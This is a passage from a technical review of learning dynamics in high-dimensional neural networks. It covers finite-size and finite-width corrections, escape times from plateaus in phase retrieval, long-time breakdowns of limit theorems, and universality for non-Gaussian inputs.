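Barber and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss that favours a fixed ordering of the student units by length. From the nearly symmetric start, the student then avoided the plateau and learned much faster, and the finite-size corrections became much smaller. When the teacher's vectors have equal lengths, however, the penalty keeps the student from matching them exactly, so it has to weaken during training.

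### Diffusion around a fixed point

Near a fixed point at m = 0, the magnified overlap z = √d·m moves even though the deterministic solution does not, as in the spiked matrix model. It typically follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion whose drift is proportional to its distance from zero. z settles into a Gaussian distribution of fixed width if the drift points toward zero, and grows exponentially if it points away.

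Rangriz worked out this limit for a single neuron that learns a teacher with the same activation function. The direction of the drift depends on the activation's information exponent. This is the order of the first non-zero term after the constant when the activation is expanded in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for a Gaussian input. If the exponent is 1, the activation has a linear part, which pulls the student toward the teacher even at m = 0. Rangriz considers exponents of 2 and above, for which m = 0 is a fixed point.

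Phase retrieval, with activation a², has exponent 2. When the student's length is free to change, the magnified overlap follows

dz = 6(1 − q)z ds + 2√(γq(15q² − 18q + 15 + Δ)) dB,

with q the squared length of the weights and Δ the noise variance, as before. The drift therefore points away from zero if q is below 1 and toward zero if q is above 1.

For small γ, q settles near 1/3 and z grows at a rate of about 4. At γ = 0.05 without label noise, q settles at 0.38 and the rate is 3.7. Solving the equation for a student that starts with q at 0.38 shows that gradient noise makes the eventual variance of z 28 percent larger than the random starting overlap alone would. Solving the deterministic equations from each run's measured overlap therefore removes most, but not all, of the early spread between runs.

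Rangriz uses a squared loss without the factor ½, so the constant c in the step size c/d is γ/2. As found earlier, when there is no noise, q always diverges if γ exceeds about 0.18. In terms of c, this threshold is (√10 − 1)/24, or about 0.0901. At Δ = 1, it falls to 0.080.

The drift pulls z back only if q settles above 1, which requires strong label noise and a step size within a narrow range. Rangriz shows that Δ must exceed 4 and c must be greater than 1/(12 + Δ) but no greater than the threshold for divergence. At Δ = 10, this range is only 0.0455 to 0.0475. A slightly smaller step lets the student escape from m = 0, and a slightly larger one makes its length diverge.

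When the exponent is 3 or more, the drift always pulls z back toward zero, provided q has reached a fixed point. For example, with the activation a³ − 3a, small γ and no label noise, the student's squared length first falls to about 3γ, where only gradient noise keeps it from reaching zero. Then z returns to zero at a rate of about 9 and fluctuates with variance 21γ, compared with 3γ in a direction unrelated to the teacher. The student therefore overlaps more with the teacher than with a random direction, but the overlap remains of order 1/√d and does not build up over any fixed span of s.

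The method also applies to non-Gaussian inputs. Gheissari and Jagannath checked that statistics magnified by √d still satisfy the conditions of the limit theorem for such inputs.

### Starting points that decide the outcome

Sometimes a starting overlap of order 1/√d determines where training ends, because it keeps its sign even as its size vanishes in the limit. In the XOR problem of Ben Arous and colleagues, the data form four clusters. The clusters centred at μ and −μ have one label and those at ν and −ν have the other, where μ and ν are perpendicular. The network has four ReLU units, and training also adjusts their output weights.

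To classify all the data well, the network needs one unit for each cluster. The sign of a unit's output weight doesn't change during training. A unit with a positive output weight moves toward μ or −μ, not toward ±ν, and the sign of its tiny starting overlap with μ determines which. Units with negative output weights divide between ν and −ν in the same way.

Training succeeds only if the starting signs cover all four clusters. Ben Arous and colleagues find the probability of this in two stages. First, two of the four output weights must be positive and two negative, which has probability 6/16 = 3/8. Then each pair must split between its two clusters, with probability ½ per pair. The probability of success is therefore 3/8 × ½ × ½ = 3/32, and the probability of a poor classifier is 29/32, as given earlier.

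This calculation first takes d to infinity, then assumes the clusters are very tight. In 500 runs from random Gaussian starts at d = 500, the proportions of good and poor classifiers were close to those predicted.

Each hidden unit is equally likely to go to any of the four clusters, so for p units the formula of Ben Arous and colleagues is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 − 4(3/4)^p + 6(1/2)^p − 4(1/4)^p.

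This is 9 percent for four units, 62 percent for eight and 96 percent for sixteen.

A simpler problem has two clusters, one for each label, and a network with two hidden units. Training produces a good classifier with probability ½ and otherwise one that misclassifies half the data. The poor classifiers are unstable fixed points, but gradient noise does little to move the network away from them. Near these points, the noise pushes the magnified statistics along only one direction, and it cannot move the network to the good solution if the clusters are infinitely tight. With slightly spread clusters, the network can reach the good solution, but only on a much longer timescale.

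In problems like these, the standard deviation in the slope test levels off instead of falling like 1/√d. To check the deterministic equations, we group the runs by their starting signs and compare each group with the solution that has the same signs.

### Finite width

A limit can also be inaccurate because the number of hidden units p is too small. Mean-field theory averages over infinitely many units. A network approximates that average with only p units, so its predictions vary by about 1/√p between random initializations. The average prediction also differs from the limit by order 1/p, so the expansion in 1/p has the same form as the one in 1/d.

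In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) derive this expansion for networks whose features change substantially during training. They start from the DMFT equations for infinite width and calculate how much each averaged quantity varies at finite p. They then track how a deviation in one quantity, such as the error on a training example, affects the others at later times.

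The lazy regime, where the features stay fixed, shows the basic mechanism. For a single training example with label y and an initial output of zero, the error at time τ is ye^(−Kτ). Here K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a gradient step on one example changes the output on another, or in this case on the same example. K differs slightly between random starts, with variance V/p. Expanding the exponential gives

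variance of the error ≈ (V/p) y²τ² e^(−2Kτ).

The variance rises at first because networks with different K learn at different speeds. It peaks at τ = 1/K and then falls to zero as every network fits the example.

When the features can change, the error and the kernel affect each other. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256 on one example and found variances close to those the theory predicted. Stronger feature learning made the variance of the training error peak earlier and lower, and reduced the variance of the predictions on a new input. Networks with stronger feature learning were therefore closer to their infinite-width limit than lazy ones.

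Larger data sets require wider networks. In a two-layer linear model with n training examples, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the shift in the average adds a term of order 1/p to the training loss, but the variance adds one of order n/p. Each example's error fluctuates, and these fluctuations add up over the data set even if the total signal stays the same. The expansion breaks down when n is comparable to p. In one-pass training, the input dimension d takes the place of n, so the variance is of order d/p.

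The shift in the average also matters for image recognition. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, with eight random starts at each width. Averaging the outputs of the eight networks removes much of the variance, but the averaged narrow networks still learned more slowly than the wide ones. At large widths, the fitted learning rate was below its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/p, and higher-order terms became visible at widths of around 100. Rescaling time by the fitted rate made the training losses of the averaged networks coincide, so most of the finite-width correction to the average training curve was a change of speed.

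The full calculation is impractical for deep networks on large data sets because it requires a matrix whose number of entries grows as the fourth power of the product of the number of time points and the number of examples. With 100 time points and ten examples, the matrix already has on the order of 10¹² entries. The derivation is also not rigorous.

*Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) proves a central limit theorem for quantities measured in practice, such as the loss or the prediction on a given input, in two-layer networks trained by SGD. Earlier theorems described fluctuations in the distribution of the hidden units. To leading order, the fluctuation of a smooth function of that distribution is the function's derivative times the distribution's fluctuation. The deviation of the measured quantity from its limit, multiplied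 by √p, therefore becomes Gaussian. Part of its variance comes from the random starting weights and the rest from SGD noise accumulated during training. Larger batches reduce the part from SGD noise.

Depth can increase finite-width errors before training begins, because each layer passes its random deviations to the next. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) studies how similarly a random network represents two inputs after many layers. With Gaussian starting weights, the leading correction is proportional to depth divided by width. Orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths up to a common factor, remove this leading term. They also control the fluctuations of the neural tangent kernel, on which the speed of lazy training depends.

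Bounding the finite-width error throughout training is a separate difficulty. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) notes that earlier results covering all times applied only as the width went to infinity, so they did not give a sufficient width for a particular network. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives a finite-width bound for all times when the target is noiseless and the infinite-width network's loss meets two conditions. If its excess loss falls at least as fast as τ^(−b), and the integral of the square root of that loss over all time is at most of order log d, the squared gap between the finite- and infinite-width networks' outputs is at most a power of d times p^(−min(1, b/6)). For b = 6 or more, the bound shrinks with width as 1/p, the rate the expansion predicts. For b = 3, it shrinks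 only as p^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many hidden units.

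## Errors from long training times

A limit theorem for training usually fixes a time horizon and then lets d go to infinity. It guarantees that theory and simulation agree up to that horizon once d is large enough, but the required d may grow with the horizon. If the decisive part of training comes later and later as d grows, the theory can be accurate over every fixed horizon and still miss that part. Many of the error bounds in earlier sections have the form e^(ct)/√d for some constant c. Such a bound is useful only while t is below (log d)/(2c), which is only 6.9 when c = 1 and d is one million.

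### A power law that ends at finite d

Linear regression with n = d shows the effect without any nonlinearity. Under gradient flow on n = 2d isotropic examples, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is close to 0.086, so the limit and a large finite system both end in exponential decay at nearly the same rate. At n = d the Marchenko–Pastur density extends down to zero, where it is about 1/(π√λ). Without label noise, and starting from r = 1, the excess risk at large gradient-flow time τ is therefore about

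∫ e^(−2λτ)/(π√λ) dλ = 1/√(2πτ).

This is 0.04 at τ = 100 and 0.004 at τ = 10,000, and the power law continues for ever.

According to the density, about (2/π)d√λ eigenvalues lie below λ. This count reaches one at λ ≈ 2.5/d², so the smallest eigenvalue of a finite system is of order 1/d². Once τ is well beyond d², only the slowest direction still contributes noticeably to the risk, and the risk falls exponentially. This change happens near τ = 10,000 for d = 100 and near τ = 1,000,000 for d = 1,000.

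Without label noise the mismatch is harmless, because by τ = d² the predicted excess risk is only 0.4/d. With label noise it is serious, because in the limit the noise adds about 0.66σ²√τ to the excess risk, which grows without bound. At finite d the growth stops at times of order d², typically at a level of order dσ². For d = 100, the predicted noise contribution is 66σ² at τ = 10,000 and 209σ² at τ = 100,000, by which time most finite systems have levelled off. The final level depends mainly on the smallest eigenvalue, which varies so much between data sets that the average final level is infinite.

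### The escape time in phase retrieval

One-pass phase retrieval has a more troublesome version of the problem, because there the strict limit predicts no learning at all. For a student of length 1, the overlap m with the teacher obeys the equation derived earlier,

dm/ds = m[4(1 − 6γ)(1 − m²) − 2γΔ], with s = γt.

A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d. As d → ∞ this goes to zero, which is a fixed point of the limiting equation, so in that equation training never starts. Arnaboldi and colleagues instead start the equation from a finite system's actual overlap and calculate when the solution leaves the plateau.

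While m is small it grows like e^(κs), with κ = 4(1 − 6γ) − 2γΔ. The excess risk is 2(1 − m²), so it has fallen by a fraction T of its initial value when m² = T + (1 − T)m₀², where m₀ is the starting overlap. Setting m₀²e^(2κs) equal to this gives the escape time

s = log(T/m₀² + 1 − T)/(2κ).

Replacing m₀² with its average, 1/d, gives what Arnaboldi and colleagues call the annealed escape time. Dividing by γ converts it to t, the number of samples per dimension. That number is smallest at γ = 1/(12 + Δ), where κ = 2.

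When there is no label noise, γ = 1/12, and excess risk falls by 50 percent, the formula becomes t = 3 log(d/2 + ½). This gives about 15 samples per dimension at d = 300, 22 at d = 3,000 and 29 at d = 30,000. Each tenfold increase in d adds about 6.9 samples per dimension.

The theorem for fixed t still holds, but it is of little use here. Solving the full equation from m₀ = 1/√d gives an excess risk at t = 22 of 0.33 for d = 300, 1.32 for d = 3,000 and 1.90 for d = 30,000. These values approach the limit's prediction of 2 as d grows because larger systems take longer to start learning. For d = 300, the limit therefore predicts no learning at a time when the run has almost finished.

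### What later noise changes

The annealed formula leaves out three effects. Growth slows as m approaches 1, the starting overlap varies between runs, and each new example adds noise after the start. For the same settings, the times to a 50 percent fall, in samples per dimension, are:

| d | Annealed formula | Full equation from m₀ = 1/√d | Full equation, averaged over random starts | The same, with later noise |
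|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 |
| 3,000 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 25.8 |
| 30,000 | 28.8 | 30.9 | 34.7 | 32.7 |

The last column uses the diffusion dz = 2z ds + 2 dB, which the magnified overlap z = √d·m follows near the fixed point at these settings. Early noise grows along with the starting overlap, and the total effect of the noise is the same as doubling the starting variance of z from 1 to 2. This makes the average escape earlier by 3 log 2, or 2.1 samples per dimension, at every d. If every run starts at exactly m₀ = 1/√d instead, the noise delays the average escape by about 1.3 samples per dimension.

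These shifts are small compared with a total of 20 or 30, as Arnaboldi and colleagues also found in simulation. At d = 3,000, they ran SGD repeatedly from one starting point and compared it with the deterministic equation and with a diffusion. The diffusion reproduced the spread between runs, which the deterministic equation does not, but gave nearly the same escape times. They concluded that randomness during training does not help the student leave the plateau. They also averaged the escape-time formula over random starts, which they call the quenched version. For a 50 percent fall at the best step size, this version gives the values in the last column of the table, because it ignores both the slowing and the later noise, and the two errors happen to cancel.

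This conclusion seems to contradict the work of Ben Arous and colleagues and of Rangriz, who treat fluctuations as essential near a fixed point, but the two sides start from different equations. In the strict limit, m₀ is zero and only fluctuations can produce motion. An equation that starts from m₀ ≈ 1/√d is a corrected limit, because it already includes the largest finite-size fluctuation, the one in the starting weights. It omits the noise after the start, which would be enough by itself to cause escape. At these settings, a run that starts at exactly m = 0 escapes after the same average time as a noise-free run from a random start.

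Widening the student shortens the plateau, but its length still depends on d. For a student that averages p units with squared activations, at its best step size and without label noise, the escape time is about 3 log d samples per dimension for p = 1, 0.57 log d for p = 10 and 0.5 log d for very large p. At d = 3,000, the annealed formula gives 3.8 samples per dimension for ten units and 22 for one. These formulas assume fixed output weights. In simulations at d = 1,000 with 20 and 50 units, the escape time was about the same when the output weights were also trained, although the curves differed afterwards.

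### From linear to polynomial sample counts

How fast the escape time grows with d depends on the information exponent k. Near m = 0 the average gradient pulls the overlap up with a strength μ of order m^(k−1), while gradient noise lowers it through the length constraint, as in phase retrieval. For a step of size δ, the net change in m is therefore about

δμ − ½δ²dm,

up to constants. The best step size is δ = μ/(dm), and the gain is then μ²/(2dm). Adding up the steps needed to go from m₀ to an overlap of order one gives a number of samples proportional to

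d ∫ m/μ² dm = d ∫ m^(3−2k) dm, with the integral starting at m₀ ≈ 1/√d.

The integral is constant for k = 1 and logarithmic for k = 2. For larger k, its lower end dominates, which gives d^(k−1) samples in total.

| k | Example of an activation | Samples needed | At d = 1,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | a² | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | a³ − 3a | d² | 1 million |
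| 4 | a⁴ − 6a² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

For k = 2, the best step size near the start is of order 1/d, the critical scaling. For k = 3 it is of order d^(−3/2), so a step size of γ/d is too large at large d for any fixed γ. This agrees with Rangriz's finding that at step size γ/d the drift returns the magnified overlap to zero for every exponent of 3 or more. A one-pass theory at the critical scaling will then match a simulation perfectly over any fixed t, with both remaining on a plateau.

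*Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) obtains the two polynomial rows for an unsupervised problem in which a single neuron receives d inputs that are mixtures of K hidden sparse signals, and has to find one of the signals. If the signals have a skewed distribution, the pull near zero overlap m is of order m², and the learning time grows like d²/log K. If they are symmetric, the pull is of order m³ and the time grows like d³/(log K)². The logarithms appear because the neuron can go to whichever signal is closest, and the largest of K random overlaps is about √(2 log K) times the typical one. In simulations of the skewed case with K = d, averaged over 100 runs, the time to reach an overlap of 0.7 followed the predicted scaling.

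### Thresholds for learning from reused data

Reusing examples reduces how many the student needs, but the training time can still grow with d. Arnaboldi and colleagues cite a result that wide quadratic networks trained by gradient flow on a fixed data set can solve phase retrieval with 2d examples, in a training time of order log d. DMFT covers only a fixed number of steps, during which the student's overlap with the teacher is still zero in the limit, so its predictions stop just before the student starts to recover the teacher.

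Montanari and Wang use the DMFT solution to study the next stage. They calculate the spectrum of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, at the point gradient descent reaches after a fixed number of steps. If n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue, −h, whose eigenvector overlaps with the teacher. The loss curves downward along this direction, so each step of size η should multiply the small remaining overlap by about 1 + ηh. The overlap starts at 1/√d, so it then reaches order one after roughly log d/(2 log(1 + ηh)) steps. Below the threshold, after enough steps, no eigenvector of the Hessian carries information about the teacher.

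For noiseless phase retrieval with a single GeLU neuron (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU) and the Huber loss, the predicted threshold is n ≈ 6.0d. Montanari and Wang ran 60 trials at each of several values of n/d, for d between 1,000 and 4,000, and the success rate from random starts rose near the predicted threshold. The best spectral method, which estimates the teacher from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the examples, works above n = 0.5d. Gradient descent started from this estimate needed about a fifth as many examples as from a random start.

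The threshold also explains the later part of the run at d = 5,000 and n = 17.5d described earlier. After the neuron had fitted the training examples, the overlap rose abruptly and the gap between training and test loss closed, a pattern known as grokking. As n/d approaches the threshold from above, h goes to zero and the escape time grows without bound. When a run has learned nothing, the cause may therefore be too few examples or too few steps, and it is impossible to tell which from the test loss alone.

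If the label depends on several directions, a network can learn some of them quickly and others slowly. Suppose the label is a generic symmetric function of two teacher outputs. The network can learn the sum of the two teacher vectors in a fixed number of steps, but it can learn their difference only after a negative eigenvalue appears. A fixed-time theory therefore correctly predicts the first fall in the loss but not the second.

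Montanari and Wang proved their results about the Hessian, but they argued only heuristically that a negative eigenvalue leads to learning after about log d steps. Their simulations support this argument. The threshold also depends on the order of limits, since they let d go to infinity first and then the number of steps.

### A theorem that covers long times

With many examples per dimension, rigorous results go further. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) studies full-batch gradient descent on labels that depend on a single teacher direction. It compares the weights with a deterministic path, a combination of the starting weights and the teacher whose coefficients follow two recursive equations. For Gaussian inputs this path is gradient descent on the test loss. After k steps, the distance between the two is at most

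M_k/√(min(d, n/d)),

up to powers of log d, where M_k measures how far training has amplified earlier errors.

Without further assumptions, M_k can grow exponentially, so the bound covers only a small multiple of log d steps. No general theorem could cover many more, because nonconvex gradient descent can diverge soon afterwards. The bound improves if the deterministic path converges to the teacher. The initial search may then take up to (log d)^100 steps, provided it does not amplify errors too much. After the search, each step shrinks the errors, and the theorem holds for up to n^100 steps.

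For randomly initialised phase retrieval with non-Gaussian inputs, the theorem requires a large data set, with n much larger than d². A rough comparison of the error bound with the starting overlap suggests why. The overlap is about 1/√d and the bound is at least √(d/n), so the bound can be smaller than the overlap only when n exceeds d². At d = 10,000 and n = 100d, for example, the bound is at least 0.1 and the overlap is about 0.01.

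The theorem is not useful when n is proportional to d. The weights then contain noise from the data set that does not vanish, so no deterministic path can describe them. DMFT applies instead, but only for a fixed number of steps. The 2025 paper lists the conditions under which DMFT remains valid for long times as an open problem. The step missing from Montanari and Wang's February 2026 work is a case of the same problem.

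### Wide networks that overfit late

Small errors can also build up after the student has found the teacher. Montanari and Urbani studied this in two-layer networks that average p hidden units and also train the output weights. They took d to infinity first and then let p grow, with n/(pd) fixed. The clock is again s = τ/p. (Their own time is s divided by n/(pd).) With noisy labels that depend on one direction, and output weights that start at order one, they found three regimes:

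| Time s | Output weights | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| of order 1 | of order 1 | training and test loss fall together |
| between 1 and p | growing, but well below √p | training loss falls slowly; test loss changes little |
| of order p and beyond | of order √p | training loss goes to zero; test loss rises |

Mean-field theory describes only the first regime. In the simplest case, where the teacher has the same activation as the student, the theory predicts that the network learns the teacher and then stays at the noise floor forever. In the third regime, a real network leaves that point, and its hidden units' overlap with the teacher falls to order 1/√p. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

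To find when mean-field theory fails, they expanded the common output weight A in powers of 1/p:

A(s) = A_∞(s) + A₁(s)/p + …

The correction A₁ obeys linear equations and grows in proportion to the time s. At the mean-field fixed point, the gradient of the test loss is zero, but the network can still lower its training loss by fitting some of the label noise. This increases the output weight at a rate of order 1/p, so the weight changes by an amount of order one when s reaches order p. The correction is therefore negligible at any fixed time when p is large, but becomes as large as the mean-field solution at times of order p.

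The time of order p is an extrapolation. The expansion holds at fixed s, and Montanari and Urbani assume that it continues to hold at later times. Their numerical solutions of the DMFT equations support the extrapolation, because plots of A/√p against s/p for different widths nearly coincide. The widths were too small to show how long the change itself takes. They proved only that the gap between test and training loss stays small while s is well below p^(1/4), and that the network follows mean-field theory up to times of order (log p)^(1/3). At p = 10,000, p^(1/4) is 10, a thousandth of the time at which the expansion suggests a breakdown.

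Other initializations have different timescales. If the output weights start at order √p, the lazy regime, the network learns the best linear approximation to the target by the time s is of order 1/p. When s is of order 1, the training loss falls again but the test loss stays constant, because the hidden weights move in directions orthogonal to the teacher. If the labels are pure noise and the output weights start at order one, an extra stage occurs when s is of order √p, during which the hidden weights change substantially but the training loss barely changes. Simulations of SGD on two-layer networks agreed well with the DMFT curves, despite the theory's Gaussian approximation.

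### Shifting and rescaling time

An error in the escape time grows with d, whereas a step-size error stays constant and an ordinary finite-size shift shrinks. It delays the whole fall in the loss without changing its shape. In the phase-retrieval example, the excess risk falls from 90 to 10 percent of its initial value in 3 log 81, or about 13, samples per dimension at every d. The curves coincide when each is shifted by 3 log d.

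Brito compared runs of the Hebbian neuron at several values of d from 10 to 160, with one run at each value. The learning times differed widely, but the curves looked similar in shape after each was shifted in time so that all of them crossed an overlap of 0.75 at the same moment. Because each shift is fitted to its own curve, the alignment at the crossing is guaranteed and isn't evidence for the prediction. The prediction can be tested by comparing the shapes away from the crossing and by checking whether the fitted shifts grow with d at the predicted rate.

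A shift is not always the right adjustment. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied networks whose effective weights are w = ½(u² − v²), coordinate by coordinate, where every u and v starts at the same value β. (They write α.) Here β plays the part that the starting overlap plays in phase retrieval. With unlimited data and a weight-decay penalty of strength λ, each effective weight follows

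dw/dt = −√(w² + β⁴e^(−2λt)) (w − w⋆) − λw,

where t is their time variable and w⋆ is the teacher's weight.

When the starting scale β is large, the network first fits the data like a linear model, then switches to a sparser solution that generalises better near t = 2 log(β)/λ. Measuring time from that switch removes β from the equation exactly, so a time shift correctly aligns runs with different β. For small β and no penalty, the solution starts out as w = β² sinh(w⋆t), which reaches order one near t = 2 log(1/β)/|w⋆|. Weights with w⋆ = 1 and w⋆ = ½ therefore begin to grow at 2 log(1/β) and 4 log(1/β). No single shift can align both events for different values of β, but dividing time by log(1/β) can. In simulations at d = 200, Nishiyama and Imaizumi found that dividing time by log β aligned the transitions for large β, and dividing by log(1/β) aligned them for small β. A test of finite-size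 error would vary d in the same way that they varied β.

Sometimes it is better to plot results against a quantity other than time. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) analyses a network of N randomly coupled units whose activity is chaotic before training. The network slowly learns to produce a constant output, which it also receives as an input, and this feedback suppresses the chaos as the output grows. For one coupling strength, the theory predicts that the chaotic fluctuations vanish when the output divided by √N reaches 0.2. The learning rate affects when the network reaches this value but not the value itself. Comparing runs at equal output therefore separates an error in the transition itself from an error in its timing. Montanari and Urbani similarly plotted training loss against A/√p, and the curves for different widths approached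 a common limit.

### Averages over runs with different escape times

The average loss represents individual runs well when they fluctuate slightly around a common curve, but not when they escape a plateau at different times. Suppose the loss drops suddenly from 1 to 0 at t = 20 in half the runs and at t = 30 in the rest. Between these times the average loss is ½, but each run's loss is either 1 or 0.

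In phase retrieval with the settings used above, the escape time has a standard deviation of 6.7 samples per dimension across random starts. This spread comes from the logarithm of the starting overlap, so it does not shrink as d grows, although its ratio to the mean falls like 1/log d. About 8 percent of runs start with an overlap less than a tenth of the typical size, and without later noise these would escape at least 14 samples per dimension later than a typical run.

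These late runs make convergence look slower. After a run escapes, its excess risk falls like e^(−t/3). The chance that a run has not yet escaped falls only like e^(−t/6), so the late runs eventually dominate the average, which also falls like e^(−t/6). Fitting an exponential to the average curve would therefore give half the true rate at every d.

It is better to record each run's escape time, report the distribution of those times, and average the curves only after aligning them where they cross the same level. The deterministic equation, started from each run's measured overlap, predicts both the run's escape time and the shape of the curve as it falls.

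## Errors from data that are not Gaussian

Most of the equations so far assume Gaussian inputs. If the real inputs have a different distribution, the resulting error, unlike a finite-size error, can remain however large d becomes. To identify it, we repeat the simulation with Gaussian inputs of the same mean and covariance. The gap between simulation and theory disappears if the shape of the distribution caused it.

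One-pass regression on inputs of varying contrast is a simple example. Let each input be √c times a standard Gaussian vector, where c is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the covariance is the identity. They are not independent, however, because they share the factor c. The squared term in the recursion for the excess risk r contains (v·x)²‖x‖², which is proportional to c², and the average of c² is 1.25. The limit is therefore

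dr/dt = −(2γ − 1.25γ²)r + γ²σ²,

and SGD becomes unstable at γ = 1.6 instead of 2. For γ = 1 and σ² = 1, the final average excess risk is:

| d | Inputs of varying contrast | Gaussian inputs, same mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.379 | 1.020 |
| 1,000 | 1.338 | 1.002 |
| Limit | 1.333 | 1 |

At γ = 0.1 the two limits differ by only about 1 percent, because gradient flow on the test loss of a linear model depends only on the covariance. The error from non-Gaussian data shrinks as γ falls but persists as d grows, so it can look like a step-size error. Replacing the inputs distinguishes the two errors.

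The two simulations should use the same d, γ, teacher and starting weights, and the teacher should label the new inputs. Real labels have no known teacher, so for a linear model we can draw inputs and labels together from a Gaussian with their measured joint mean and covariance. The best linear fit then acts as the teacher, and the residual becomes noise independent of the inputs. If the data form clusters, we replace each cluster with its own Gaussian, because a single Gaussian would merge them.

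If the theory uses the wrong covariance, the gap remains until the covariance is corrected. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, setting them all to 1 in the theory would change the predicted excess risk at t = 10 from 0.016 to 0.00005.

### Why different distributions can give the same curve

Suppose the input coordinates are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment κ. For a Gaussian κ is 3, and for coordinates equal to 1 or −1 it is 1. The fourth moment of the projection a = w·x is then

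E[a⁴] = 3q² + (κ − 3) Σⱼ wⱼ⁴.

If every weight is of order 1/√d, the last sum is of order 1/d and the fourth moment approaches its Gaussian value. By the central limit theorem, the whole distribution of a approaches a Gaussian. The student's and teacher's projections also approach a joint Gaussian, so the averages in the limiting equations do not change.

For isotropic regression with independent coordinates, the Gaussian limit predicts the average curve even when the weights are not spread out. The average of (v·x)²‖x‖² is (d + κ − 1)r for any weight error v, compared with (d + 2)r for Gaussian inputs. Using non-Gaussian inputs therefore changes the average curve only by order 1/d, which is an ordinary finite-size error.

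Nonlinear models are more sensitive to non-Gaussian data. Gheissari and Jagannath give a counterexample in phase retrieval, where the teacher's coordinates all equal 1/√d but the student starts at w = (1, 0, …, 0). The projection a is then the single coordinate x₁, however large d is. If the input coordinates are ±1, the student initially outputs 1 on every input, and its excess loss is 1 instead of the Gaussian value of 2. At γ = 0.05, without label noise, the Gaussian equations predict that the student's squared length initially falls at a rate of 0.28 per unit of t, but with ±1 coordinates it rises at 0.02.

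They prove that the limits differ whenever κ is not 3, except possibly at one step size, where the changes in drift and gradient noise cancel at the start. In the ±1 example, they cancel at γ = 0.2. With Gaussian inputs, the choice of coordinate axes makes no difference, because the distribution is the same after any rotation.

The Gaussian equations can fail more badly when the teacher depends on only a few coordinates. If w⋆ = (1, 0, …, 0) and the input coordinates are ±1, the noiseless label is always 1. The labels then contain no information about w⋆, although the Gaussian equations predict that a student with some initial overlap can recover it.

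### The universality theorem for one-pass SGD

In December 2025, Gheissari and Jagannath proved that the overlaps follow the same differential equations for a broad class of distributions. In this class, each input is one of a fixed number of cluster centres plus a vector of independent coordinates with mean zero and equal variance. The coordinates need 24 finite moments for logistic regression and more for losses that grow faster. The loss must depend on the input only through a fixed number of projections. It must also be smooth, which allows tanh and smoothed ReLU units but not ordinary ReLU units.

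The starting weights, cluster centres and teacher vectors must also be spread out, with no coordinate larger than d^(−1/2+ζ) for some ζ below 1/8. Gaussian starting weights satisfy this with high probability once d is large enough, but d = 10,000 is usually too small. At that dimension the bound is at most 3.2 times the typical size of a coordinate, while the largest of 10,000 Gaussian coordinates is usually about four times that size.

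Under these conditions, the limit holds over any fixed range of t. The critical step-size scaling is also the same as for Gaussian data.

Most of the proof shows that the weights stay spread out during training. The average change in a student weight on coordinate j is at most proportional to the largest student weight on that coordinate, plus a small error, so the weight can grow at most exponentially in t. As with the overlaps, the random changes add up to about √(t/d), which is the size of a typical weight when t is of order one. As long as the weight vectors keep a bounded length, they stay spread out for a small multiple of d log d steps, but escape from a plateau may take a larger multiple.

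This result also proves a version of the "deep Gaussian equivalence conjecture" that the inputs to the hidden units remain approximately Gaussian during training.

Convergence can be slow. The proof bounds the error in the average updates by a term of order Σⱼ|wⱼ|³, which is about 1/√d for evenly spread weights. At the edge of the allowed range, the bound shrinks only as d^(−1/8). An error that shrank this slowly would fall by just 23 percent between d = 100 and d = 800, so someone reading simulation results could easily mistake it for a permanent error.

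The theorem can be extended to coordinates with different distributions, but they must be independent and have equal variance. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues allow correlated inputs, but only Gaussian ones. They expect their method to work for some other distributions that concentrate strongly. Neither theorem covers correlated, non-Gaussian inputs in a nonlinear model.

Dependence between coordinates can matter even in linear regression. *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* notes that in the extreme case of one-hot inputs, which have a single non-zero coordinate, SGD on a quadratic loss behaves like full-batch gradient descent. For such inputs, steps on different coordinates do not interfere.

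Suppose each input has one nonzero coordinate i, chosen at random and set to ±√(dλᵢ) with random sign, so that the covariance has eigenvalues λᵢ. Each step that draws coordinate i multiplies the weight error on that coordinate by 1 − γλᵢ. For γ = 1 and eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, this factor is −0.9 or 0.9, so every squared error decays at the same average rate. Without label noise, the excess risk is e^(−0.19t), or 0.15 at t = 10, more than nine times the value for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. Individual runs still concentrate around this curve as d grows, so a small spread between runs does not show that the Gaussian equations apply.

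### Fluctuations depend on more of the distribution

Even when the differential equations agree, the random motion near a fixed point may not. In a second counterexample, Gheissari and Jagannath use the activation a³ + a² − 3a, a teacher whose coordinates all equal ρ/√d, and independent inputs with a non-zero third moment μ₃. With b = w⋆·x, the average of a²b is

μ₃ Σⱼ wⱼ²w⋆ⱼ = μ₃ρq/√d.

Some error terms are zero for Gaussian inputs but, for other inputs, shift the student's overlap m with the teacher by an amount of order 1/√d. This shift disappears in the deterministic limit, but it adds a constant drift to the magnified overlap z = √d·m.

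If z would grow at rate g without the extra drift b₀, adding the drift has the same long-term effect on the mean of z as shifting its starting value by b₀/g. This can change which direction the student takes and when it leaves the plateau, but the typical escape time still grows like log d.

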